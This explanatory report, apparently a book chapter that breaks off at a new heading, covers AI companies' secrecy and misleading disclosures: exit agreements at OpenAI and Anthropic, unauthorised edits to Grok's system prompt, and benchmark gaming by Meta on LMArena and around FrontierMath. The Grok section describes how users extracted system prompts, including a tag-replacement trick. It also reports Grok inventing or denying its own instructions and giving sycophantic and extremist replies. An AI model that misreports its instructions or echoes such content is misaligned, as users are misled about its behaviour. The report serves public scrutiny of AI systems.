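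The complaint relied on Rule 21F-17. As Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) explains, the rule forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Fixing the contract afterwards is not a complete defence. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, the SEC penalised the engineering company KBR even though KBR had agreed to change the contract's wording.

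The letter alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reports to the SEC, that staff needed the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and that they had to waive whistleblower awards. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) summarised the letter more strongly, as claiming that the agreements barred staff from telling the SEC about violations at all.

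The 2024 release does not go that far. Paragraph 5 allowed signers to give information to any state or federal investigation, but paragraph 12 required the chief operating officer's written consent before they disclosed anything confidential about the business, and it made no exception for regulators. A lawyer could probably have reconciled the two paragraphs, but an employee with seven days to sign might well have concluded that talking to the government was risky. The whistleblowers also complained about employment contracts, so the release alone is not enough to judge whether they were right.

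The allegation about awards has better support. The SEC can pay a whistleblower 10% to 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. In paragraph 5, signers gave up any "monetary or other recovery" if an agency pursued claims on their behalf. OpenAI could argue that this doesn't cover an award for a tip, but the SEC has punished similar language. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) describes a case against the shoe retailer Foot Locker, whose separation agreements let former staff take part in SEC investigations but made them waive any award.

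OpenAI replied to the Post that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. On 1 August, Grassley (2024) asked Altman for the revised agreements, the number of employees who had sought permission to speak to federal authorities since 2023, and the number of SEC investigations OpenAI had faced.

The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, told the Post that the SEC had responded to the complaint. By early December 2026 the SEC had announced no action against OpenAI, so the claim that the agreements were illegal remains disputed. Debevoise wrote in March 2026 that the SEC had given less priority to cases under the rule. Penalties have also shrunk, from the $18 million J.P. Morgan paid in January 2024 to the $148,000 Foot Locker paid for 148 agreements. At Foot Locker's rate of $1,000 each, the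 penalty for even a thousand OpenAI agreements would have been $1 million, when investors valued the company at $86 billion.

### Anthropic's agreements

In mid-2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic had also asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had never tied such terms to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said this conflicted with Anthropic's mission, and that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June, two weeks after the first Vox article. He added that anyone who had signed was free to say so.

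Habryka thought the reply implied that the old agreements had merely been unclear about secrecy, when the ones Habryka knew of plainly forbade any mention of the clause. When pressed on this, McCandlish wrote in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies* that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement, which was an indirect admission that it had.

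The AI researcher Neel Nanda signed an exit agreement with a ban on criticism and a secrecy term after leaving Anthropic in mid-2022, having worked there for six months. In *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, Nanda wrote that Anthropic gave cash in return and did not threaten to take back earlier pay, though Nanda had no equity to lose. Anthropic lifted both terms when Nanda asked.

The two companies' clauses limited people's freedom to speak in much the same way, but refusing cost far less at Anthropic, where someone who turned down the severance agreement lost money they had not yet earned. Nanda still came to think that the freedom to speak had been worth more than it seemed at the time, but was not sure about choosing differently if the offer came again. Many people will probably accept a clause like this for a modest sum, especially if they have no particular complaint when they leave.

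### What changed and what remained

OpenAI removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and told former staff in a memo that it would not enforce the clause in agreements they had already signed. CNBC reported that the memo also dropped the non-solicitation terms, which typically stop people from recruiting former colleagues. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) said "a majority" of past employees were released, because OpenAI made an exception for mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. Senior people are the most likely to have negotiated such terms, so the exception may cover some of the people who know the most. Anthropic also kept its mutual agreements.

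OpenAI's announcement did not mention the Aestas agreement. The company promised not to cancel vested units, but when asked about tender offers it said only what it expected. Vox urged it to commit to never excluding critics from them.

Ordinary confidentiality duties also stayed in force. Most employers impose them, and companies can fairly protect their trade secrets, but these duties limit what even a willing critic can reveal. When current and former OpenAI staff called in June 2024 for a right to warn the public about AI risks, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggested that their remaining agreements might explain why they gave so few specifics. The line between criticism and confidential information was still disputed in October 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers. Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*,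 reported that the researchers attributed their firing to their outspokenness, while the company said they had mishandled sensitive information.

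## Unauthorised changes to Grok's instructions, 2025

When Grok's instructions changed in 2025, users of the social network X sometimes noticed within hours, because the instructions affect replies that anybody can read. OpenAI's exit agreements, which only departing staff saw, stayed secret for years.

Elon Musk controls both X and xAI. Grok is a chatbot with its own website and app, and it also replies publicly to X users who tag it. Musk advertises it as "maximally truth-seeking", so a hidden instruction to protect his reputation would mislead its users, whether or not it was legal.

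### Reading a system prompt by asking for it

A chatbot receives its system prompt and the user's messages as one continuous text, which it extends a word or so at a time. It can therefore copy out the prompt on request, much as it could repeat a paragraph the user pasted in. Developers sometimes add an instruction to keep the prompt secret, but this is only more text and often fails. The Verge article *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* reports that people extracted the instructions of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, including one to keep its internal name, Sydney, secret.

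A model asked about its instructions composes an invented answer in the same way as it copies a real one, and a leading question encourages invention. In May 2025 Grok told some users that it had instructions to treat "white genocide" in South Africa as real, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). When CNBC asked whether anyone had programmed it to promote the idea, Grok denied it, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported. The two answers can't both be right, and a reader can't tell from the answers alone which to believe.

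A model is unlikely to invent the same wording in many separate conversations, but one that can search the web may repeat a prompt that somebody else has posted. Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* describes a possible case from July 2025. Grok 4 Heavy, available only on a $300-a-month plan, replied that it could not show its prompt, and agreed when a user suggested that it had orders to refuse. Another user then asked it to replace the formatting tags in the text, and it produced what looked like a prompt. The screen may simply have failed to display the tags, or Heavy may have searched for the ordinary Grok 4's prompt and returned that. Willison thought nobody outside could rule out the second explanation. Public collections such as *System Prompts Leaks* let users compare wordings, but they also give models that search the web more prompts to copy.

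A prompt the company has published is a better check, as long as it matches the one in use. Confirmation from the company establishes what the instruction was, but not who wrote it or why.

### February 2025

Within days of its release, Grok 3 gave answers that embarrassed its owner, Elon Musk. When users asked who in the United States deserved the death penalty, it named Donald Trump and, in some replies, Musk. It also called Musk the biggest spreader of misinformation. xAI added a line to the prompt that stopped Grok from answering questions about who deserved the death penalty, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025).

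By 23 February users had extracted a different line, from the part of the prompt about searching. It told Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". VentureBeat credits the screenshots to an X user known as "Wyatt Walls", and other users reported the same wording. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder who led its engineering, confirmed the instruction that day and said the company had removed it as soon as people pointed it out. If the line was added with Grok 3 or later, it took about a week at most to become public.

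Babuschkin blamed an employee who had joined from OpenAI and, he wrote, "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". The employee had thought the change would help and had not asked anyone to confirm it. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, also quotes Babuschkin as saying that "Elon was not involved at any point". Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, publicly asked whether people could really change Grok's prompt without review. The Decoder reported that the change had gone unnoticed in a review before a larger update. If so, a reviewer was also to blame, and the employee's unfamiliarity with xAI's culture does not fully explain what went wrong.

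Babuschkin also argued that the system had worked, since xAI deliberately left its prompts open to users. But the prompt included an instruction that Grok should never display it. Babuschkin said this was meant to keep Grok from including the text in replies by accident. That is plausible, because Grok did show the prompt when users asked for it, but xAI was still relying on somebody to ask.

In April, The Decoder asked Grok 2 and Grok 3 the same question about misinformation in several wordings. Both said the biggest source was hard to identify, which differed from Grok's earlier answers. xAI said the prompt had not changed. When someone called for openness about xAI's other ways of controlling Grok, Babuschkin replied "Good point". No public evidence shows whether xAI retrained the model, filtered its answers or made no deliberate change.

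### 14 May 2025

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X. For several hours, the bot brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers, in answer to questions about baseball, video games and the streaming service HBO Max. When users pointed out that this was off-topic, Grok apologised but then brought up South Africa again.

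Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, was the first to document the pattern, and CNBC and Gizmodo confirmed it independently. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, gave Grok a photograph from a dog show and asked whether it was true. Grok replied about South African farmers. Chatbots normally vary their answers, but Grok's replies made nearly identical points, so Golbeck concluded that someone had "hard-coded" them, Newsday (2025) reported. Golbeck guessed that whoever did it had meant the answer to come up less often. Two computer scientists who spoke to 404 Media also suspected an edit to the system prompt, because that is the quickest way to alter a bot if one doesn't care what else changes.

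Grok itself produced a supposed text of the instruction. According to *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa*, the text told Grok in part to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real" and to reflect this even in answers to unrelated questions. Such an instruction would explain the replies very well, but Grok had been writing about South Africa all day and could have invented the text. xAI has not released the altered prompt, so the exact wording is disputed.

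Late on Thursday xAI said that "an unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic", against company policy. By then someone had deleted many of the replies. The company had waited nearly two days after the change, and had ignored reporters' questions for more than one of them, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. It made three promises:

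- xAI would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change.
- Additional checks would stop employees from altering the prompt without review, since someone had "circumvented" the existing process.
- A team would monitor Grok's answers around the clock and deal with problems that automated systems missed.

heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* found mostly technical instructions in the published files and no sign of political steering. xAI had already restored the earlier prompt, however, so the files could not show what had gone wrong. They did include a line telling Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to "mainstream authority or media".

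In another reply, on 15 May, Grok doubted that the Nazis had killed six million Jews and suggested that someone might have manipulated the figure for political reasons. xAI attributed this to the same unauthorised change. It is unclear whether that change was still in place, because the South African replies had largely stopped by the night of Wednesday 14 May and xAI said when the change went live but not when it was removed. The approved instruction to distrust the mainstream may have contributed as much as the unapproved one.

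### The promises tested in July

In June, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. On the first weekend of July, xAI added a line to Grok's prompt telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. By Tuesday 8 July, Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler", making insinuations about a Jewish surname and recommending Adolf Hitler as the person to deal with "anti-white hate". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) linked this behaviour to the new line, which xAI removed that Tuesday.

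xAI gave a different explanation when it apologised late on Friday. As Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports, the company said that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. Staff had then run ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the bad replies continue. They blamed three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human without repeating what the post had already said. Together, xAI said, these had led Grok to echo whatever extremist material was in the thread.

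Willison searched the history of xAI's published prompts for the line about offending people and did not find it. An outsider investigating with the public files would have blamed the weekend edit and never seen the text that xAI considers responsible. The weekend edit may have contributed too, but nobody outside the company can repeat xAI's experiments without knowing exactly what Grok was running on. Willison noted that xAI was updating the public files by hand, and recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it went into use.

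It is less clear whether xAI broke its promise about review. The company called the July update a mistake and did not suggest that an employee had evaded the rules. Its explanation leaves two possibilities: either a reviewer approved the update without noticing the old instructions, or the new checks covered edits to the prompt but not changes to the code that assembles it.

The monitoring was slow at best. The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. on Tuesday 8 July. xAI says its staff saw the bad replies that morning, so they left the bot running for at least three hours after noticing. In its framework for managing AI risks, xAI (2025) later presented Grok's public availability as an example of evaluating a model in real use and reducing risks in real time, though members of the public did much of the evaluating on 8 July.

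### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

The same week, xAI released Grok 4. Users noticed from its displayed reasoning summaries that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinion when they asked for its own on a controversial subject. The data scientist Jeremy Howard asked about Israel and the Palestinians and found that 54 of the 64 citations concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). TechCrunch got similar results on several other topics.

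Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced the behaviour on the first attempt by asking "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict" and requesting a one-word answer. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". For another user, it searched for its own past statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison changed "who do you" to "who should one", Grok left Musk out and wrote a long comparison of both sides.

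Neither the prompt that Grok gave Willison nor the instructions for its search tool told it to consult Musk, and the prompt called for sources representing all sides. Willison guessed that Grok could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, and so used Musk's opinion as a guide to its own. On 15 July xAI largely confirmed this account. It added a line to the prompt saying that "Responses must stem from your independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

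xAI also corrected a smaller problem that came from searching. Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web, found the jokes about the previous week and answered "MechaHitler".

### What a published prompt leaves out

The text in xAI's public files is one of several things that determine Grok's answers. Training can make a model favour a person or a political position without any written instruction. Platformer recalls a 2024 demonstration in which Anthropic amplified the part of its model Claude that represents the Golden Gate Bridge, after which Claude brought the bridge into everything it wrote. That closely resembled Grok's behaviour in May, but it wasn't caused by a prompt. Search results and other people's posts are added to the prompt only when a user asks a question, so they can't appear in a file published beforehand. The code that assembles the prompt can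 also add instructions, as it did on 7 July.

Because Grok's prompts were published, the New York Times could test the chatbot on 41 political questions from the survey organisation NORC, using the prompts that xAI had used on different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that, when asked about political violence, Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics under the prompt of 16 May, but said under that of 6 July that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. By 11 July xAI's updates had moved more than half the answers to the right and about a third to the left, according to the Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A version for businesses that ran without these prompts was much more neutral.

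This is good evidence that the published instructions had a political effect but controlled that effect only loosely. The method cannot detect a change made in training. It also cannot recreate Grok as it was on 8 July, because the public history of the instructions lacks at least one line that xAI says was active.

In November 2025 the version of Grok on X began to praise Musk absurdly, calling him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and cleverer than Albert Einstein. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reported his explanation, which was that users had tricked it. Some users certainly were trying to get silly answers. But when a reporter asked the private chatbot to compare Musk with James, it said that James had the better physique, according to The Verge's *Grok’s Elon Musk worship is getting weird*. That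 suggests a cause specific to the version on X. xAI had updated the public prompts three days earlier, but the additions included a ban on "snarky one-liners", which hardly explains the praise, and the cause remains disputed.

xAI's public prompt files are also incomplete. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* found that Grok's website exposed the instructions for various characters, including one instructed to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) lists five sets of prompts in xAI's repository that November, none of them for these characters.

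Even so, xAI was publishing more than most of its competitors, and reporters kept using the files. In January 2026, during an outcry over sexualised images made with Grok, Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"* quoted published safety rules that banned child sexual abuse material but also told Grok to "assume good intent" in requests for images of young women. xAI had not updated the rules for two months, and X declined to comment on them. The xAI repository was still public in 2026, although Willison wrote in April that year that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to publish the prompts for its chat products.

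### Why nobody outside knows who made the changes

| Change in Grok's behaviour | Began | First report | Exposure lag | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring sources critical of Musk and Trump | February 2025 | By 23 February | About a week at most | Prompt line, admitted |
| Softer answers about Musk and Trump | After late February | 13 April | Up to seven weeks | Unknown |
| "White genocide" replies | 14 May | 14 May | Hours | Prompt change, admitted; wording disputed |
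| Antisemitic replies | 7 July | 8 July | Less than a day | Old instructions, by xAI's account |
| Searches for Musk's views | 9 July | By 11 July | Two days or less | Model's own reasoning, by xAI's account |

Grok answers thousands of people publicly on X, so when a crude change produces strange replies, users can compare them immediately. The Grok cases were therefore among the fastest exposures of the period. Reports that Grok had become more cautious about Musk took longer to appear, because each cautious answer looks reasonable by itself. If the 14 May instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, few people would have found the answers odd enough to investigate.

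Evidence of who edited a prompt would be in xAI's internal change history and access logs. Users' screenshots don't show it, and neither does the public repository, because its files are uploaded by hand and its history records those uploads rather than the original edits.

The claim that Musk had no part in the February change therefore rests on Babuschkin's word. In May xAI did not even identify a type of employee. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* pointed out that xAI's statement strongly implied an insider was responsible but did not quite say so. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* listed a political stunt, a disgruntled employee and a failed experiment as possible explanations. Musk often made similar claims about South Africa, and many people concluded that he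 was responsible. Those claims are weak evidence, because an employee who wanted to please or embarrass him might have chosen the same subject.

xAI could have let an outsider inspect the logs with the names removed, but its promises in May concerned future changes only. Lawsuits may force it to disclose more. Court discovery revealed OpenAI's use of LibGen, and xAI, which by October 2026 called itself SpaceXSI in SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), is facing several cases about Grok. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) describes one by a former engineer. In November two state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies, alleging that choices made in building Grok led to the spread of child sexual abuse material and other non-consensual intimate images, according to AP's *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce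 nudity* (2026). These cases are not mainly about the edits of February and May 2025, so the names of the people who made them may never come out.

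## Meta's specially tuned Llama 4 and other misleading test results

As with xAI's public prompt files, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company's published test scores apply to the product they are using. In April 2025 Meta advertised a new model, Llama 4 Maverick, with a score from a different version. Outsiders noticed within two days, but they took much longer to learn that the leaderboard that produced the score let companies test many versions privately and publish a single result. Companies sometimes publish safety reports late or not at all, but they usually publish test scores on launch day because the scores help sell the model.

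### How votes become a rating

LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, is a website where the public compares chatbots. A visitor types a question and gets answers from two models, which the site selects and labels "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor then votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and learns the models' names only afterwards, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains.

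Counting wins would favour a model that had faced weak opponents. LMArena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method common in sports rankings, which gives each model a rating R and predicts the result of any pairing:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A computer finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely. Only the gaps between ratings matter, since adding 100 points to every rating wouldn't change any prediction. If A has 1417 points and B has 1277, the exponent is −140/400 = −0.35. Ten to that power is about 0.447, so A should win 1/(1 + 0.447) of the votes, or 69%. A model with a 20-point lead should win only 53%, an advantage few users would notice.

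The method can rank two models that were never compared directly by using their results against shared opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) points out that this assumes the votes are an unbiased sample of each model's performance. The ratings measure only what voters like, which may include length and a friendly tone as well as accuracy.

### Llama 4 in April 2025

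Meta released Llama 4 on Saturday 5 April 2025. In its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta credited Maverick with "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". (People still call LMArena's ratings Elo, after the chess rating system it originally used.) The score put Meta second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the same announcement, Meta invited developers to download Maverick.

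The Llama 4 model that people could download differed from the one on LMArena. Testers found that it performed noticeably worse, and people reading Meta's documentation found a note that the LMArena version was "optimized for conversationality". According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks*, TechCrunch was the first to report this. The Verge treated the note as an acknowledgement that the public had received a different model. heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* was stricter, objecting that Meta never actually said the score did not apply to the free model.

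LMArena responded late on 7 April, US time. It published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's head-to-head contests, including the questions, answers and votes. In a statement that Willison reproduced, LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised this model to appeal to human voters. LMArena also promised to test the public version.

The published contests showed why voters might have liked the experimental model. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena's optional Style Control correction estimates how much length and formatting sway voters and removes that part of the score. With it on, the experimental model fell from second place to fifth. Fifth is still high, so length and formatting explain only some of its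 success. The rest may have come from better answers or from its tone, which the correction does not cover.

By 12 April the public version, which had not earned the result Meta advertised, was on the leaderboard in 32nd place. TechCrunch, quoted in FeedBagel's *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models*, reported that it ranked below GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The Decoder warned against reading too much into the ranking, because many of the gaps were marginal and an older Chinese model, Qwen 2.5, ranked above the widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On an index of standard tests from the firm Artificial Analysis, the public Maverick beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet and came one point behind GPT-4o.

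Document checking exposed the misleading result within two days of the announcement, and LMArena corrected it about five days later.

### Meta's defence and LeCun's account

A Meta spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, confirmed to The Verge that the model tested on LMArena was a custom variant, but did not apologise. Gabriel said that "we experiment with all types of custom variants" and that this one "also performs well on LMArena". Gabriel added that Meta had now released its open version and looked forward to seeing how developers customised it.

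Meta had a fair defence against the charge of cheating LMArena, since the site's rules did not explicitly forbid customised models and Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name. That defence is weaker for the announcement, which showed developers the high score next to an invitation to download. Willison told The Verge that the score was "completely worthless to me", since nobody outside Meta could use the model that had earned it.

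A more serious rumour was that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the tests' questions and answers. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, said this was "simply not true" and "we would never do that". He said people were seeing uneven quality because services were still setting up the new models. No public evidence shows that Meta trained on test answers.

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged': Departing Meta AI Chief Confirms Llama 4 Benchmark Manipulation* treated this as confirmation, but outsiders had established only that Meta used one customised model on one leaderboard. LeCun implied that Meta had also chosen models to suit other tests.

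LeCun was senior enough to know, but he was also leaving to found his own company. *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as 'Young' and 'Inexperienced'* (Small, 2026) reports that he used the same interview to criticise the man Meta had put above him. No public document shows which model took which test, so the wider claim is best treated as disputed. LeCun also said that Mark Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved and had "basically sidelined the entire GenAI organization". If that is true, the affair had much larger consequences inside Meta than the company's public statements suggested.

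### The best of 27 equal models

Later in April 2025, Singh and colleagues published a study of LMArena that covered two million votes and 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They reported that the site let some companies enter several unreleased versions of a model under code names, see their scores, and then make only one public.

Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 anonymous versions from Meta and ten from Google. Another 16 from Meta were on a separate leaderboard for questions about images, bringing its total to 43. To identify them, the researchers collected about 5,800 contests from the site and recorded the anonymous models' answers about their identity. Those answers can be wrong, so the count is an estimate. But according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, LMArena confirmed the practice,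 saying that it had helped Meta test Llama 4 before release "like we have helped many other model providers".

Private testing can raise a published score even if none of the versions is better than the others. Suppose a company enters 27 equally good versions, each with a true rating of 1300. LMArena has a limited number of votes on each, so the measured ratings scatter around 1300, with a standard error of, say, 10 points. If the company publishes only the highest rating, it will be about 1320 on average, because the largest of 27 random draws from a bell curve averages 2.0 standard errors above the mean.

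| Equal versions tested | Average excess of the best score, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 27 | 20 |
| 50 | 22 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first ten versions. Twenty points would mean little to a user, but scores on the leaderboard are close together. In March 2025 Singh and colleagues entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice without telling LMArena. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four models from other companies or laboratories could fit between them. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

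LMArena correctly objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two copies' margins of error overlap, so the difference between their scores is statistical noise. The margins are roughly 20 points either way, and if they are the usual 95% intervals, two copies of one model would differ by about 12 points on average. But this also supports the researchers' argument, because a company that may discard the lower score can publish one that is higher only by chance.

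The researchers were less careful about the size of the effect. They estimated it by simulation, reporting in one place that ten versions add about 100 points and in another that 20 add about 50. LMArena replied that the result depends on how much the simulated models vary, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated the true gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The bell-curve method gives about 14 points for the same case, so LMArena's estimate looks reasonable.

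LMArena also argued that the bias disappears as new votes arrive, and that a good test should help companies find their best model. Both points hold if the company releases the version it tested and readers wait for the new votes. But companies advertise their rank on launch day, and Meta never released the experimental version that came second. Luck was probably not the main reason for that result, because the experimental version wrote in a visibly different style.

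Part of the dispute was about favouritism. Singh and colleagues called private testing an unstated policy that benefited a few large companies, and they found no private models from academic laboratories. LMArena answered that it had published its policy in March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many versions as its system had room for. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Eight of the study's 13 authors worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclosed this, and said that Cohere had never tested privately before their own experiments. LMArena has industry connections too. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper describing its method, acknowledges partial support from Google and Microsoft.

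Some of the disagreements are about definitions. LMArena complained that the study put open models' share of the votes at only 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. The study's figure covers only fully open-source models. It lists models such as Llama, whose weights anyone can download, separately at 29.7%, and the combined share of 38.6% is close to LMArena's figure.

The study also found that training on LMArena data more than doubled a model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so LMArena denied that the result applied to human votes. Singh and colleagues pointed out that ArenaHard's scores correlate closely with LMArena's. That is a weak reply, since scores on two tests can correlate for ordinary models and still diverge for a model trained to do well on one of them.

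The private testing took longer to become public than Meta's specially tuned Maverick. Cohere researchers learned of it in November 2024, when they asked LMArena why one of their models was getting so few contests, and they published their findings about five months later. If the practice began when the policy was written, it took 13 months to become public. The private testing has been admitted, but how much it distorted the rankings is still disputed.

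### What LMArena changed

After the Maverick affair LMArena said it was updating its policies to support "fair, reproducible evaluations". Its reply to Singh and colleagues added more specific plans:

- It would state explicitly that every developer may test several versions before release.
- It would mark models that it had retired from the contests. The researchers had counted 205 that it had quietly stopped showing, against 47 on its official list.
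- It would call a score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after release, if the developer had tested more than ten versions at the same time.

The last of these addresses the selection effect. LMArena used to publish a score once a model had 2,000 votes, including those from the private test. With that many votes, the standard error is about 8 points, and the top scorer among 27 equally good versions would be rated about 16 points too high. Another 2,000 votes would halve the excess. But a company that tests exactly ten versions avoids the label and can still expect a score about 12 points too high.

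Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena for stronger rules that would permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and set a public limit of perhaps three private versions at a time. LMArena's plans included neither. Its first response had disappointed Willison. It stressed that LMArena publishes only the score of the model a company releases, but a company can look at all the scores before choosing which model to release.

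It is unclear how consistently LMArena has applied the provisional label. In August 2026 the site, now called Arena, still had the reply online, which described the changes as "preliminary plans". Those plans still allowed the central practice of testing several versions and publishing one. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, from November 2026, still describes the leaderboard as widely cited, so the controversy does not seem to have reduced its influence much.

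### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

A company can also choose among versions if it has its own copy of a test and can run it as often as it likes. OpenAI had such a copy of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI announced in November 2024. The problems were unpublished so that no model could learn the answers in training. According to The Decoder, OpenAI presented its o3 model on 20 December with a score of 25.2%, compared with a previous best of 2.0%.

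On the same day, Epoch released a fifth version of its paper on the test that added a line thanking OpenAI for its support. The first four versions had not mentioned OpenAI. In January 2025, a contractor for Epoch pointed this out in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems. Epoch had made them sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to email problems to anyone, but many of them did not know who was paying.

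Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in the comments. He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the questions and solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch also conceded that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that the sponsor was an AI company.

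Besiroglu had described the 50 problems as a safeguard that let Epoch check models independently. But at about the same time, Epoch's lead mathematician wrote that the group was still developing the problems and had not yet verified o3's score, which OpenAI had already advertised.

Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. OpenAI had not answered a question about this when Meyer (2025) reported on the dispute in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* on 21 January. OpenAI staff later said that they had downloaded the problems only to evaluate the model, long after finalizing its training data, and had seen o3's results only after choosing the final version. Epoch's lead mathematician personally believed the score was genuine, and no public evidence shows that it was not.

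Commenters on the LessWrong post pointed out that a company can benefit from a private test without training on it. It can try out many small models and keep the design changes that raise the score. On 300 problems, a score near 25% has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so picking the best of 27 equally good versions would add about five points by luck, far too few to explain a jump from 2%. But repeated testing could have guided OpenAI towards real improvements on this kind of problem, an advantage its competitors did not have.

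The funding stayed secret for about six weeks after the first version of the paper, and OpenAI's access to the solutions for about ten. Epoch, at least, has admitted keeping both secret. They were exposed by an affected party, one of the contractors from whom Epoch had withheld the information, although much of the evidence came from comparing versions of the paper.

Epoch AI promised that future contributors would know about industry funding and data access before they took part. By October 2026 it had a public list of donors with dates, amounts and often purposes, such as $2.74 million in March 2026 for tracking data centres. The list is a sign of openness about money, but it doesn't cover what Epoch tells mathematicians about who will see their work.

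### Google's Gemini video

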